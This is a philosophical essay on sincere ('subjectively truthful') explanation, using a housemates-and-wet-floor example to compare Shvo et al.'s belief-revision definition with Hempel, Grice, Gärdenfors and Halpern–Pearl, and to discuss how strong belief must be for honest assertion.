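# Subjective truthfulness in explanation: giving only causes one believes

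## Sincere explanations and correct explanations

An explanation answers the question of why something happened or why something is so. People judge explanations by two standards. An explanation is correct if the cause it names is real and did produce the thing in question. It is sincere if the person giving it believes it. An explanation can meet either standard without the other, though the two usually go together, since most people say what they think happened and are often right. In *Towards the Role of Theory of Mind in Explanation*, the computer scientists Shvo, Klassen and McIlraith (2020) named the sincerity standard subjective truthfulness and illustrated it with a story about housemates.

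Mary, Bob and Tom share a house. While Tom is away on business, Mary and Bob find a hole in the roof and call a handyman. It rains that night before he can come, and the floor gets wet. Bob sleeps in a windowless room and misses the rain. Tom gets home that night and notices the rain, but doesn't know about the hole. In the morning Mary tells Bob that it rained and Tom that there is a hole in the roof.

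Mary could instead have told Bob that Tom poured water all over the floor. If Bob accepted this, the wet floor would make sense to him. But Mary does not believe it, and for that reason alone it is not a subjectively truthful explanation.

Mary is the explainer and Bob is the listener. In philosophers' terms, the wet floor is the explanandum, the thing to be explained, and the rain coming through the hole is the explanans, or stated cause, which someone offers to explain it. Both terms come from Hempel and Oppenheim's *Studies in the Logic of Explanation* (1948), a founding paper of the modern philosophy of explanation. Hempel and Oppenheim applied them only to sentences, so for them the explanandum was the sentence describing the wet floor. Shvo and colleagues use "explanandum" more loosely, for the thing itself, which is precise enough here.

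### What explains, and who explains

The verb "explain" takes two kinds of subject. Rain explains the wet floor, and Mary explains the wet floor to Bob. The rain would explain the wet floor even if nobody ever mentioned it, but Mary's explaining is an act that needs a listener. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2018), a survey of research on explanation in philosophy and the social sciences, quotes the psychologist Denis Hilton, who says the verb has three places to fill: someone explains something to someone.

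Carl Hempel later drew the same distinction. In *Aspects of Scientific Explanation and Other Essays in the Philosophy of Science*, he wrote that explaining something to a person means making it intelligible to that person, and that an account that does this for one person may not do it for another. His example is a man in a newspaper story who could not understand why his house got cold whenever he watched television in winter. The man only had to hear that the set stood right under the thermostat and warmed it, which shut off the heating. Someone who did not know what a thermostat does would have needed more. Hempel compared this with mathematical proof. An argument may convince a beginner but not a mathematician, yet mathematics also needs a notion of proof that does not depend on whether anyone is satisfied. He wanted the same for scientific explanation.

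Miller himself divides explanation more finely, into the cognitive process of working out a cause, the product of that process, and the social process of passing it on to a listener. Correctness applies to the product, while sincerity concerns whether the explainer passes on the cause she arrived at. When Mary blames Tom, her thinking about the floor is sound, but she gives a different cause from the one she concluded.

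Some theories of explaining don't allow for this. Harding, Gerstenberg and Icard, in *Toward a Formal Pragmatics of Explanation*, model a speaker who answers a "why?" question. They count a "because" statement as true only if the factor it names is an actual cause, which in simple cases means that the event would not have happened without it. Their speaker chooses a statement by weighing how much it will help the listener act well against the effort of producing and understanding it. But her choice is based on the actual causal situation, so her beliefs cannot differ from the facts. To describe Mary's story about Tom, a theory has to represent Mary's beliefs separately from the facts.

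### Four things Mary might do

Suppose, then, that the facts stay fixed: rain came through the hole, and Tom spilled nothing. Only Mary's beliefs and her words vary.

| | The stated cause is true | The stated cause is false |
|---|---|---|
| **Mary believes it** | Mary heard the rain. She tells Bob that it rained. *Sincere and correct.* | Mary slept through the rain but saw Tom in the hall with a bucket. She concludes that he spilled it, and tells Bob so. *Sincere, not correct.* |
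| **Mary does not believe it** | Mary slept through the rain and thinks that Tom spilled his bucket. To keep the peace she tells Bob that it rained. *Correct, not sincere.* | Mary heard the rain. She is annoyed with Tom, and tells Bob that he poured water on the floor. *Neither.* |

In the case where Mary covers for Tom, she tries to deceive Bob but accidentally tells him the truth. In the case where she saw the bucket, she doesn't lie, but Bob ends up with a false belief about Tom. Checking only for correctness would pass the first explanation and fail the second, while checking only for sincerity would do the reverse.

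"True" in the table means that the stated cause is true and also accounts for what is being explained. If Tom had spilled a glass of water in the kitchen, saying so would be true but would not explain the puddle under the hole. Hempel discussed a harder case, from the philosopher Michael Scriven, in which wartime saboteurs dynamite a bridge after an atomic bomb is released but before it arrives. The bomb goes off above the spot, and such bombs do destroy bridges, so one can seemingly explain the loss of the bridge by the bomb without saying anything false. Hempel replied that the explanation also needs the premise that a bridge was still standing when the pressure wave arrived, and this premise is false. On his view, the premises that an explainer leaves unspoken must be true as well.

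"Does not believe it" also covers more than one state of mind. Mary may think the stated cause is false, as in both examples in the table, or she may have no opinion. If she slept soundly, saw no bucket and says "it must have rained" just to have something to say, she neither believes nor disbelieves that it rained.

### Why a correct explanation needs a true explanans

Hempel and Oppenheim held that to explain an event is to deduce it from general laws and particular conditions, which together form the explanans. They set three logical requirements (the deduction must be valid, it must actually use a law, and the explanans must be testable) and one empirical requirement, that the sentences of the explanans be true. They considered requiring only that the available evidence strongly support the explanans, but rejected this for a reason that still persuades many philosophers. An account might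 fit all the evidence at an early stage of a science and be refuted by later findings. Under the weaker requirement, it would have been a correct explanation until it was refuted, but people would ordinarily say that it had only seemed correct.

In the formal part of the paper, they separate this demand for truth from the other requirements. Let *E* be the sentence describing the event, *T* a general sentence and *C* a sentence about the particular case. The pair (*T*, *C*) is a potential explanans for *E* if *E* follows from *T* and *C* together but not from *C* alone. They add a condition to exclude trick derivations that would let any law explain any fact. The pair is an explanans if *T* and *C* are also true.

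Both of Mary's stories fit this pattern:

- **Rain:** *T* is "whenever rain falls on a roof with a hole in it, the floor below gets wet", and *C* is "rain fell on this roof, which has a hole in it above this floor".
- **Tom:** *T* is "whenever someone pours water over a floor, the floor gets wet", and *C* is "Tom poured water over this floor".

Each pair yields "this floor got wet", so each is a potential explanans. Bob, who saw nothing, cannot tell from the logic which to accept. Only the rain pair is an actual explanans, because only its *C* is true.

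The definition refers to *T*, *C* and *E* but not to a speaker, so the pair has the same status whether Mary believes the rain story, a stranger tells it, or nobody tells it. Hempel intended this. The truth requirement therefore distinguishes between the columns of the table but not between its rows. Even the weaker requirement that he and Oppenheim rejected would not have been a test of sincerity, since evidence can support a claim that the speaker does not accept.

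Ordinary usage is less consistent than the definition. In 2008 a reader of the website AskPhilosophers asked whether explanation is factive, that is, whether only something true can explain. The reader wrote that saying the butler did it with the axe seems to explain a murder if the butler was a nasty character with a grudge, but that if he is innocent, it seems wrong to say anyone has explained the murder. The philosopher of science Marc Lange (2008) answered in terms of causation. One event can cause another only if both happened. If the butler never swung the axe, his swinging it caused nothing, and "Jones died because the butler killed him" is false.

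Lange then gave the case against requiring explanations to be true. Scientists comparing rival theories will say that theory A explains one fact, that theory B explains two, and that B is therefore more plausible. The theories are incompatible, so at least one theory that is said to explain something is false. One can keep the truth requirement by reading the remark as a conditional, so that A explains the one fact if A is true. This is very nearly Hempel and Oppenheim's potential explanans. Lange was less sure what to do about theories with frictionless planes and ideal gases, which seem to explain although everyone knows they are false. Whether such models can give understanding is a separate dispute. For a single event with an ordinary cause, such as a murder or a wet floor, his causal argument seems hard to reject.

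### Grice's maxim of quality

The rule about sincerity comes from the philosopher Paul Grice's work on conversation. In 1975 he proposed that people who talk in order to get something done together follow a cooperative principle, which he divided into four groups of maxims: quantity (how much to say), quality (truth), relation (relevance) and manner (clarity). The general maxim of quality is to try to make one's contribution true. Its two specific rules are not to say what one believes to be false and not to say anything for which one lacks adequate evidence.

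The general instruction mentions truth, while the specific rules mention only belief and evidence. This makes sense for advice to speakers, who can aim at the truth only by relying on their beliefs and evidence. The Mary who covers for Tom breaks the rule about belief, even though what she says is true. The Mary who saw the bucket follows that rule, since she believes the false thing she says. Whether she also follows the rule about evidence depends on how strong a reason a glimpse of a man with a bucket gives her.

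Hilton brought the maxims into the psychology of explanation. *A conversational model of causal explanation* (Hilton, 1991) argues that a good explanation satisfies all four. But it restates quality as the demand that an utterance be true or reasonably likely to be true, which leaves out the speaker's belief. Hilton's main example is the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. "Because it was launched in cold weather" was at one stage shorthand for the theory that the blast of lift-off had blown ice onto the orbiter and punctured its skin. Investigators discarded that theory, but the cold was also a cause in a later one, that it had stiffened the rubber seals of a booster rocket. The same words express a false explanation if they imply the ice theory and a true one if they imply the seal theory, so Hilton, like Hempel, requires the implied parts of an explanation to be true as well. The example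 is also hard to place in the table. An engineer who blamed the cold with ice in mind would have named a real cause that he believed in, but a listener who followed his reasoning would have been wrong about how the cold led to the loss.

Hilton also had evidence that people judge the truth of an explanation separately from its relevance. In one of his examples, a watch breaks when a hammer strikes it. When people learned that this was a routine factory test, they found "because the hammer hit it" less informative and less relevant, but no less true. In another, a worker blames his factory for his lung cancer. When people learned that he smoked heavily and that the disease ran in his family, they believed the explanation itself less. These are all listeners' judgements, and Hilton did not ask about what the explainer believed.

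Miller restored belief to the maxim of quality. He lists both of Grice's specific rules, and when he summarises Hilton's use of the maxims he renders quality, "coarsely" as he admits, as "only say what you believe". This is stricter than Grice's rule against saying what one believes to be false. The Mary who has no idea whether it rained does not believe her explanation is false, so she follows Grice's rule about belief but breaks Miller's version of it. She also breaks Grice's rule about evidence. Elsewhere in the survey, Miller calls truth necessary but not sufficient for a good explanation, and a footnote widens "truth" to include whatever the listener considers likely. So quality, as applied to explanations, has at different times meant that the explanans is probably true, that the explainer believes it, and that the listener would find it likely.

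Shvo and colleagues turn Grice's rule about belief into subjective truthfulness, which concerns the explainer, and apply his rule about evidence to the listener, as plausibility. Bob, for example, will more readily accept that it rained than that Alan Turing came by in the middle of the night and accidentally poured water everywhere. Neither criterion covers the evidence Mary has. If she blames Tom after one glimpse of a bucket, she believes what she says and Bob may well find it plausible, so she can meet both criteria even though she might be breaking Grice's rule about evidence.

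## The formal definition of a subjectively truthful explanation

A formal account of sincere explanation must distinguish Mary's beliefs from Bob's and describe what Bob would come to believe if Mary told him something. Shvo and colleagues do this with a small logic of belief. Each person in a story has an epistemic state, which determines what they believe, and a way of revising that state when they hear something new. The logic does not specify what an epistemic state consists of, so it could be a set of possible worlds, a computer program, a neural network or a human brain. A person also need not see every consequence of what they believe.

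Two operators describe these states. B_i φ means that agent *i* believes φ. [α]_i φ means that φ holds once agent *i* has revised their beliefs by α, that is, accepted α and given up any beliefs that conflict with it. For example, B_Bob rain means that Bob believes it rained, and [rain]_Bob B_Bob wet means that if Bob accepted that it rained, he would believe that the floor is wet. The operators can also be nested. B_Mary B_Bob ¬rain means that Mary believes that Bob believes that it did not rain, where ¬ means "not".

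A bare statement such as "rain" is true or false only at somebody's epistemic state, where "true" means that this person believes it. The logic can therefore represent whether Mary believes her story, but not whether the story is actually true.

### From belief revision to sincerity

Shvo and colleagues first define what it is for α, the explanans, to explain β, the explanandum, for agent *i*. It does so if, after revising by α, *i* believes β and still has consistent beliefs. With ∧ for "and" and ⊥ for a contradiction:

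> Expl(i, α, β) = [α]_i (B_i β ∧ ¬B_i ⊥)

Older logical accounts in artificial intelligence, usually called abduction, instead define an explanation as a statement that is consistent with a background theory and, together with that theory, entails the explanandum. This definition fails if the listener initially believes that the explanandum is false. If Bob is convinced that the floor is dry, no statement consistent with his beliefs can, together with them, entail that the floor is wet. A definition based on belief revision avoids this problem because it allows Bob to give up his belief that the floor is dry.

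The best-known rules for changing one's mind are the AGM postulates, named after Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, who published them in 1985. Roughly, a person should accept the new statement, keep their beliefs consistent and give up no more of them than necessary. If the new statement conflicts with none of their beliefs, they add it and keep everything else. Shvo and colleagues prove that under these rules every abductive explanation is also an explanation in their sense. They do not require the rules in general, since real people and programs may not follow them.

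An explainer cannot look into the listener's head, so the next definition moves the whole condition inside the explainer's beliefs. From agent *i*'s perspective, α explains β for agent *j* if B_i Expl(j, α, β). Subjective truthfulness then adds one conjunct:

> B_i Expl(j, α, β) ∧ B_i α

In words, the explainer believes that α would bring the listener to believe β, and the explainer believes α.

Grice's own rule about belief would be the weaker ¬B_i ¬α in this notation. Shvo and colleagues in effect adopt Miller's stricter version by requiring B_i α. Their definition also treats belief as yes-or-no, so it cannot represent how sure Mary is.

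The first conjunct can hold even when Mary is wrong about what Bob believes. In one of the paper's variations, she mixes up her housemates and thinks that Bob noticed the rain but doesn't know about the hole, so she tells him about the hole. Bob already knew about it, still thinks the night was dry, and is no closer to believing that the floor is wet. Mary's explanation doesn't explain anything to Bob, but it is subjectively truthful because she believes that there is a hole and that hearing about it will lead him to believe that the floor is wet.

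### The housemates in symbols

In the original story Mary has her housemates straight. Her beliefs, including her beliefs about theirs, are these:

| | Did it rain? | Is there a hole in the roof? | Is the floor wet? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Mary believes** | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| **Mary thinks Bob believes** | No | Yes | No |
| **Mary thinks Tom believes** | Yes | No | No |

All three also believe that rain and a hole together make the floor wet (rain ∧ hole → wet), and each believes that the others believe it.

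Mary tells Bob that it rained, and he gives up his belief that it did not. He now believes that it rained, that there is a hole, and that rain and a hole together make the floor wet. These beliefs contradict his belief that the floor is dry, so he gives that up too and concludes that the floor is wet. Mary expects all of this, so B_Mary Expl(Bob, rain, wet) holds. The explanation is subjectively truthful because she also believes that it rained (B_Mary rain).

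Bob's last step does not follow from logic alone. The AGM postulates would also have allowed him to keep believing that the floor was dry and conclude that the handyman must already have mended the hole. The example also assumes that the housemates revise their beliefs sensibly and know this about each other. So whether "it rained" explains the floor to Bob depends on which of his beliefs he would give up first.

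Tom, conversely, heard the rain but believes that the roof is sound. When Mary tells him about the hole, he drops that belief and concludes by the same rule that the floor is wet. If she swapped the two messages, both men would go on believing that the floor is dry, because Bob already believes that there is a hole and Tom already believes that it rained. To address both men at once, Mary could say that it rained and that there is a hole.

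Now suppose that Mary tells Bob that Tom poured water all over the floor, and that Bob knows pouring water on a floor makes it wet. Bob would come to believe that the floor is wet, and his beliefs would be consistent. Mary knows this, so B_Mary Expl(Bob, pour, wet) holds. But B_Mary pour does not hold, because she does not believe that Tom poured the water. Only this second conjunct is false, so without it the definition would cover Mary's lie as well as her honest answer.

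The explanans can itself be about beliefs. In another variation, Bob, who now knows about the floor, asks why Tom doesn't know about it. Mary can answer that Tom believes there is no hole in the roof. To be sincere, she must believe that Tom believes this, even though she knows his belief is false.

### Cases that pass but should not

Shvo and colleagues do not raise the three difficulties that follow. The cases are new variations on their story.

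Suppose that the handyman mended the roof after all, on the evening before the rain, and that only Mary knows. In the night she hears the rain and sees Tom drop a full bucket. In the morning she tells Bob that it rained, which she believes. She also believes, correctly, that Bob will combine the rain with the hole he still thinks is there and conclude that the floor is wet. Both conjuncts hold, so "it rained" is a subjectively truthful explanation, even though Mary is certain that the rain never reached the floor. The first conjunct is about how Bob will reason and the second is about whether it rained, so neither requires Mary to see any connection between the rain and the puddle.

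Mary doesn't even have to believe that the floor is wet. In a case where Tom never dropped the bucket, the mended roof has kept the floor dry, and Mary knows this. She can still satisfy both conjuncts by telling Bob that it rained and expecting him to infer that the floor is wet.

In the symbolic version of the story, Bob starts out believing that the floor is dry, so he also learns from Mary's explanation that it is wet. People who ask why a floor is wet have usually seen it. In *Artificial explanations*, the philosopher Páez (2008) treats prior belief in the fact being explained as a basic difference between explanation as philosophers understand it and much of the work on abduction in artificial intelligence. "One cannot try to explain something one does not believe is true," he writes, whereas in many AI models the explanation supports a claim that the agent has not yet accepted.

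Suppose Bob is standing in the puddle when he asks, and Mary replies that it is Tuesday. Bob has no reason to doubt her, so he adds this to his beliefs and keeps the rest, including his belief β that the floor is wet. His revised beliefs are consistent and include β, which is all that Expl requires. Almost anything else Mary believes would also satisfy Expl, as long as it does not make Bob doubt that the floor is wet.

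Shvo and colleagues come close to raising this problem in an example where Mary wrongly thinks Bob already believes the floor is wet, so she thinks he needs no explanation and gives none. But someone who believes the floor is wet may still want to know why it is wet.

**The unmentioned bucket.** This time the roof does leak, but only a few drops came through, and Mary is convinced that nearly all the water came from Tom's bucket. She protects Tom by telling Bob only that it rained. She believes this, and it will satisfy Bob. Unlike the Mary with the mended roof, she also thinks the rain helped wet the floor, but she has left out the cause she considers most important.

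Another of the paper's criteria, minimality, makes this worse. Among the explanations that would work for a listener, Shvo and colleagues recommend one with no more information than the listener needs to reach β. "It rained" is shorter than "it rained and Tom dropped a bucket" and is enough for Bob, so the evasive answer is better than the full one by this criterion.

### Suspending belief in what needs explaining

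The problem with the visible puddle was known well before 2020. In *Abduction As Belief Revision*, the computer scientists Boutilier and Becher (1993) defined explanation by a conditional: α explains β if believing α would be enough to make the agent believe β. They noticed that this conditional holds automatically for an agent who already believes both α and β, "but surely arbitrary beliefs cannot count as explanations". To fix this, they imagine that the agent gives up β while keeping as many other beliefs as possible, and check whether believing α would then make the agent believe β again.

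Boutilier and Becher show that, for an agent who believes both α and β, their condition for α to explain β is equivalent to a simpler test of whether the agent would conclude that α is false on supposing that β is false. Take someone who believes that the grass is wet, that it rained and that the sprinkler was off. If this person supposed that the grass was dry, they would infer that it did not rain, but not that the sprinkler was on. So the rain explains the wet grass, but the sprinkler being off does not. Shvo and colleagues say they build on this work, but their definition omits this test.

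The idea of stepping back to an earlier state of belief comes from Gärdenfors, one of the authors of the AGM postulates. The philosopher Gärdenfors (1980), in *A Pragmatic Approach to Explanations*, argued that one can judge an explanation only relative to what somebody knows, and that the explanans must raise the "belief value" of the explanandum in a non-trivial way. The computer scientists Chajewska and Halpern (1997), in *Defining Explanation in Probabilistic Systems*, set out a later version of his definition. Let Pr be the probabilities that a person assigns now, when they are certain of *E*, and let Pr⁻ be the ones they would assign after giving up *E* and changing as little else as possible. Then *X* explains *E* for that person if:

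- Pr⁻(*E* | *X*) > Pr⁻(*E*), so that *X* would have made *E* more probable;
- Pr(*X*) < 1, so that the person does not already know *X*.

Suppose that before Bob saw the puddle, he would have put the chance of a wet floor at 0.02, or 0.9 given rain. Rain easily meets the first condition. "It is Tuesday" fails it, because learning the day would have left the chance at 0.02. The second condition adapts the explanation to the listener. In Gärdenfors's example, a Mr Johansson has lung cancer. A listener who knows that he worked with asbestos, but not what asbestos does, needs to be told that 70% of people who work with it develop the disease, while a listener who knows about asbestos but not about Mr Johansson's work needs to be told about his job.

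Chajewska and Halpern found several faults in this definition. It does not let *E* explain itself, but it does let *E* combined with nearly any unrelated claim explain *E*. "The floor is wet and the coin landed heads" would make a wet floor certain, so it counts as an explanation of the wet floor, and as the strongest one possible. The definition also ignores the prior probability of the explanans, so a common disease and a rare one tie as explanations of a symptom if they make it equally probable. Chajewska and Halpern would rank explanations both by how much they raise the probability of *E* and by how probable they were beforehand, and would leave two explanations unranked if each is better on one measure. They add that a patient who hears the diagnosis from a trusted expert does not need its prior probability and would presumably just accept it. Listeners who rely on an explainer in this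 way have little protection if she does not believe what she tells them.

### Requiring a cause

Chajewska and Halpern's most serious objection to Gärdenfors's definition is that one fact can raise the probability of another without explaining it. If someone asks a doctor why David has a certain disease, they would not accept the answer that he has one of its symptoms, even though the symptom makes the disease more probable. That would be a good answer if they had asked why the doctor *believes* that David has the disease. Chajewska and Halpern conclude that explanations of facts and explanations of beliefs must both name causes, but that the causes differ. Noticing a symptom can cause a doctor to believe that a patient has a disease, although the symptom does not cause the disease. Gärdenfors knew of the difficulty and offered a separate definition of causal explanation, but in their view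 it leaves the other faults in place.

The same objection applies to Shvo and colleagues. Suppose Bob thinks the floor is dry, and Mary tells him that water is dripping into the cellar below it. He infers that the floor is wet, and Mary believes what she said, so her remark is a subjectively truthful explanation of the wet floor. But the drip is an effect of the wet floor. Near the end of their paper, they describe an explanation as something that one agent conveys to another to "justify the latter's belief in some explanandum", and evidence can justify a belief as well as a cause can. Páez makes a similar complaint about an earlier theory of belief revision. One can work out that a flagpole is ten metres tall from its ten-metre shadow and the sun's elevation of 45 degrees. The shadow justifies the belief about the height but does not explain why the pole is that tall.

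Halpern and Pearl (2008), in *Causes and Explanations*, put causation into the definition itself. They describe the world by variables and by equations that fix how some variables depend on others. For the wet floor, let *R* be 1 if it rained, *H* be 1 if there is a hole, *T* be 1 if Tom spilled water and *W* be 1 if the floor is wet, with each variable 0 otherwise. Then:

> W = max(min(R, H), T)

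The floor is wet if it rained and there is a hole, or if Tom spilled water, or both. In the simplest cases, a factor is a cause if changing it would have changed the outcome. Halpern and Pearl's definition also covers cases with a backup, such as two arsonists who each drop a match that alone would have burned down the forest. Roughly, each match is still a cause because the fire would have depended on it if the other arsonist had not dropped his.

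An explanation is then relative to the set of situations that a person considers possible. It has to meet four conditions:

1. The explanandum is true in all of these situations.
2. In every one of them where the explanans is true, it is a sufficient cause of the explanandum, meaning a cause that may have superfluous parts.
3. The explanans has no superfluous parts.
4. The explanans is true in some of the situations and false in others, so the person considers it possible but does not already know it.

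Bob is standing in the puddle and is sure that the hole is there. He considers three situations possible: rain only, Tom only, and both. The floor is wet in all three. In both situations where it rained, the rain was a cause, so "it rained" is an explanation for him. "It is Tuesday" is not an explanation, because the day of the week causes nothing here. The drip in the cellar is not one either, because stopping it would not dry the floor. Similarly, a falling barometer makes rain more probable but has no explanatory power on Halpern and Pearl's measure.

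A person who is less certain may have only a partial explanation. For example, Victoria has a tan after a holiday in the Canary Islands, but the islands may have been cloudy and she may have got the tan in a salon. If the probability that the islands were sunny is 0.9, given that she went there and came back tanned, the holiday is a partial explanation with a "goodness" of 0.9. If Bob suspected that somebody might have mended the roof, "it rained" would also be only a partial explanation for him.

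But in the case of the mended roof, Bob is sure that the hole is still there, so the rain is a full explanation relative to the situations that *he* considers possible. Halpern and Pearl's causal condition, applied to the listener, gives the same wrong result as before. Their theory, like those of Gärdenfors and of Chajewska and Halpern, represents only the epistemic state of the person who wants the explanation. Chajewska and Halpern even assume for simplicity that the system giving an explanation and the user receiving it know the same things. Insincerity requires two people whose beliefs differ, and detecting it requires applying the causal condition to the explainer.

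### A stronger definition

None of these works contains the following definition, which combines parts of them. From agent *i*'s perspective, α is a subjectively truthful explanation of β for agent *j*, in the stronger sense, if:

> B_i Expl⁻(j, α, β) ∧ B_i α ∧ B_i Cause(α, β)

Expl⁻ is the old condition, except that the listener first suspends belief in β. If [−β]_j means "after *j* gives up β and as little else as possible", then:

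> Expl⁻(j, α, β) = [−β]_j [α]_j (B_j β ∧ ¬B_j ⊥)

A listener who did not believe β has nothing to suspend, so the original story comes out as before.

Cause(α, β) means that α and β are both true and that each separate claim in α is a cause of β, or part of one, and does not merely restate β. Mary believes this if it holds in every situation she considers possible. The general version of Halpern and Pearl's theory supports this definition of belief, since it lets a person be unsure about both the facts and which equations are right. Shvo and colleagues' logic has no causal statements, so they would have to be added.

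The two definitions give these verdicts on what Mary might tell Bob:

| Mary tells Bob | Original definition | Stronger definition |
|---|---|---|
| "It rained", in the original story | Passes | Passes |
| "It rained", when she knows that the roof was sound and Tom spilled water | Passes | Fails: she does not think that the rain was a cause |
| "It is Tuesday", when Bob can see the puddle | Passes | Fails: it would not restore his belief in the wet floor, and it is not a cause |
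| "There is a hole in the roof", when Bob can see the puddle and knows about the hole | Passes | Fails: it would not restore his belief |
| "Water is dripping into the cellar", when Bob thinks the floor is dry | Passes | Fails: the drip is an effect |
| "It rained", when she thinks that most of the water came from Tom's bucket | Passes | Passes |

Mary correctly believes that the hole in the fourth row is a cause, so her answer satisfies the causal conjunct. It still fails the stronger definition because Bob already knew about the hole. The definition therefore needs the suspension of belief as well as the causal conjunct.

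The conjunct B_i α is now mostly redundant. Since a cause must have happened, anyone who believes that the rain caused the puddle and draws the obvious inference also believes that it rained. The conjunct matters only for agents who fail to draw such inferences, which Shvo and colleagues' framework allows for. For everyone else, being sincere in this stronger sense means believing that the explanans is a cause of the explanandum. The causal condition becomes a test of correctness if it is checked against what actually happened instead of against Mary's beliefs. Halpern and Pearl mention that one could add the actual situation to their theory and require the explanans to be true in it, but they leave this optional.

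Some explanations arguably do not name causes. The number 4373 is the sum of two squares because it is a prime that leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 4, but it would be odd to call that a cause. Halpern (2024), in *Mathematical Explanations*, tries to fit such cases into the causal theory by letting a person consider "impossible" models, such as one in which 4373 is not prime. This might let the stronger definition cover mathematics too. Anyone who doubts that the word "cause" applies to such cases could replace the causal conjunct with the broader requirement that Mary believe that β is true *because* α is, but this would leave "because" undefined.

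The case in the last row of the table is harder to handle. If it rained, the roof leaked and Tom dropped his bucket, the rain counts as a cause of the wet floor, or as part of one, and Mary believes this. The equation for *W* treats a few drops and a bucketful alike, so it cannot represent her belief that nearly all the water came from the bucket. An obvious solution is to measure how much each cause contributed. Halpern (2014), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, notes that causation is typically all-or-nothing and reviews a way of assigning causes a degree of responsibility instead. With such a measure, and a model that records amounts of water, the definition could also require that Mary not believe she has left out a cause with a larger share than the one she names.

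Even this rule would need an exception. When Mary tells Tom about the hole, she rightly leaves out the rain, which did at least as much to wet the floor, because he heard it himself. So the rule should cover only causes that she thinks her listener doesn't know about. It would then conflict with minimality, because Mary would have to mention the bucket to be sincere with Bob, even though "it rained" is enough to make him believe that the floor is wet.

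## How strongly the explainer must believe the stated cause

The conjunct B_i α excludes causes on which the explainer has no view, as well as the causes she thinks are false, which are all that Grice's rule about belief excludes. Ordinary English makes it easy to confuse having no view with disbelief. "I don't think it rained" literally means only that the speaker lacks a belief, but people usually hear it as "I think it didn't rain". Linguists call this neg-raising, and the philosopher Clarke (2022), in *Strong Belief is Ordinary*, discusses it as a possible clue to how strong a state belief is. When Shvo and colleagues write that Mary "does not believe" that Tom poured the water, a reader will assume she believes he didn't, but the story fails their formula even if she has no view.

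In *Lying and Certainty*, the philosopher Marsili holds that someone who says whatever is convenient, without any opinion about whether it is true, misleads people but does not lie. That may be right about lying, but the stricter rule of giving only causes one believes suits explanation better. A person who asks why the floor is wet wants to hear what the explainer thinks happened. An explainer with no view can't tell them that, but she can say "I don't know".

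### Partial belief

Having no view also differs from being evenly divided. On a scale from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true), a person who has weighed the evidence about whether it rained and found it balanced has a degree of belief of 0.5. A person who has never wondered whether it rained has no degree of belief at all.

Marsili uses this scale to ask when a statement becomes a lie. His example is a political leader, George, who tells a journalist that Iraq has weapons of mass destruction. If George thinks this is probably true, he overstates his confidence but does not lie. If he thinks it is probably false, he lies, even though he does not fully believe that it is false. Marsili concludes that a speaker lies if he is more confident that his statement is false than true. Marsili's *Immoral lies and partial beliefs* uses another example, in which Kermit tells Elmo that there are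 chocolate cookies in the jar while giving this a probability of 0.25.

Marsili's test is strict enough to count some ordinary explanations as lies. Suppose a patient is tired all the time, and her doctor is sure that exactly one of three causes is responsible: an underactive thyroid (probability 0.40), anaemia (0.35) or sleep apnoea (0.25). If the doctor says "you're tired because your thyroid is underactive", she is offering the best explanation she has, but she is lying by Marsili's test because she thinks the explanation has a 0.60 chance of being false.

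Long explanations run into trouble even when every part is probable. A householder explains a flooded cellar by heavy rain, a blocked drain, an open window, a pump that someone had switched off and an alarm with a flat battery. He gives each part a probability of 0.9. If the parts are independent, the probability that all five are true is

> 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.59

If the parts are not independent, the probability that the whole explanation is true could be anywhere from 0.5, if at most one part can be false, to 0.9, if the parts are all true or all false together. With two more parts, all independent, it would be 0.48. The householder would then be lying, by Marsili's test, if he asserted the whole explanation, even though he is 90% sure of each part.

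### Knowledge and certainty

Many philosophers think that a flat assertion requires much more than this. Timothy Williamson holds that one must assert something only if one knows it, a rule that the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge Norms* sets out along with its rivals. The doctor does not know which of the three causes is responsible, so under this rule she must not name one. She can say that she doesn't know yet, or that it is one of the three.

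Benton, in *Knowledge is the Norm of Assertion*, supports the rule with evidence from conversation. People asked when a meeting is will reply "I don't know", although the question was about the meeting, not their knowledge. It is also nearly always fair to respond to a claim with "How do you know?"

Because nobody can know something false, this rule requires an explanation to be correct as well as sincere. A doctor who is completely convinced but wrong breaks it. Benton derives a secondary rule against asserting what one judges that one does not know. Only this secondary rule can serve as a standard of sincerity, since it depends entirely on the explainer's own judgment.

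Other philosophers require certainty. "It's your thyroid, but I'm not certain that it is" sounds about as odd as "It's your thyroid, but I don't know that it is", and a certainty rule accounts for both. *Certainty and Assertion* (Vollet 2020) defends a version in which certainty depends on the speaker's evidence, not on how sure she feels, and the standard for certainty varies with context. The doctor would presumably not meet that standard in a consultation about treatment.

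Critics of both rules say they ask too much. People often assert things on good evidence that turn out to be false, and nobody blames them. Benton replies that a speaker can break a rule without being blameworthy. In experiments he cites, about half of the participants denied that a person who broke a rule by accident had broken it at all, but participants agreed that the person had broken it "unintentionally". This reply works well for speakers who mistakenly think they know, but not for speakers who are aware that they don't. In *Assertion is Weak*, Mandelkern and Dorst (2021) describe a game-show contestant who admits that he does not know when the Seven Years' War began. When the host tells him to guess, he says "The war started in 1760". Nothing seems wrong with this, and he cannot use the excuse that he thought he knew. If explainers always had to meet the knowledge rule, they would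 have to keep quiet about many illnesses, accidents and historical events whose causes are still in doubt.

### A threshold

Under a more lenient standard, the explainer believes α if she gives it at least some fixed probability, such as 0.8. The doctor still cannot name a single cause, or even say "it's your thyroid or anaemia", which has a probability of 0.75. She could say that if the threshold were 0.7. In general, to meet a threshold, she has to make her statement vaguer until it is probable enough.

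Any particular numerical threshold for belief looks arbitrary. Marsili makes this point against a definition of lying that requires the speaker to think her statement "probably false". If that means a probability of 0.75, it is hard to see why 0.7 or 0.6 should not be enough.

The flooded cellar is a bigger problem for a threshold of 0.8, because the householder believes each of the five parts but not their conjunction. The logic of Shvo and colleagues can represent this, since it does not require people to believe everything that follows from their beliefs. But the householder's explanation passes the test for sincerity if he gives it in five separate statements and fails if he joins them with "and". Raising the threshold does not solve this, because any threshold below 1 fails in the same way for a long enough list, and a threshold of 1 is the certainty rule again. Mandelkern and Dorst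 imagine that 98 people have accepted invitations to a gala, and that each has an independent 1% chance of not coming. The probability that all 98 come is only 37%, yet "ninety-eight" is a good answer to the question of how many guests there will be.

### Weak belief

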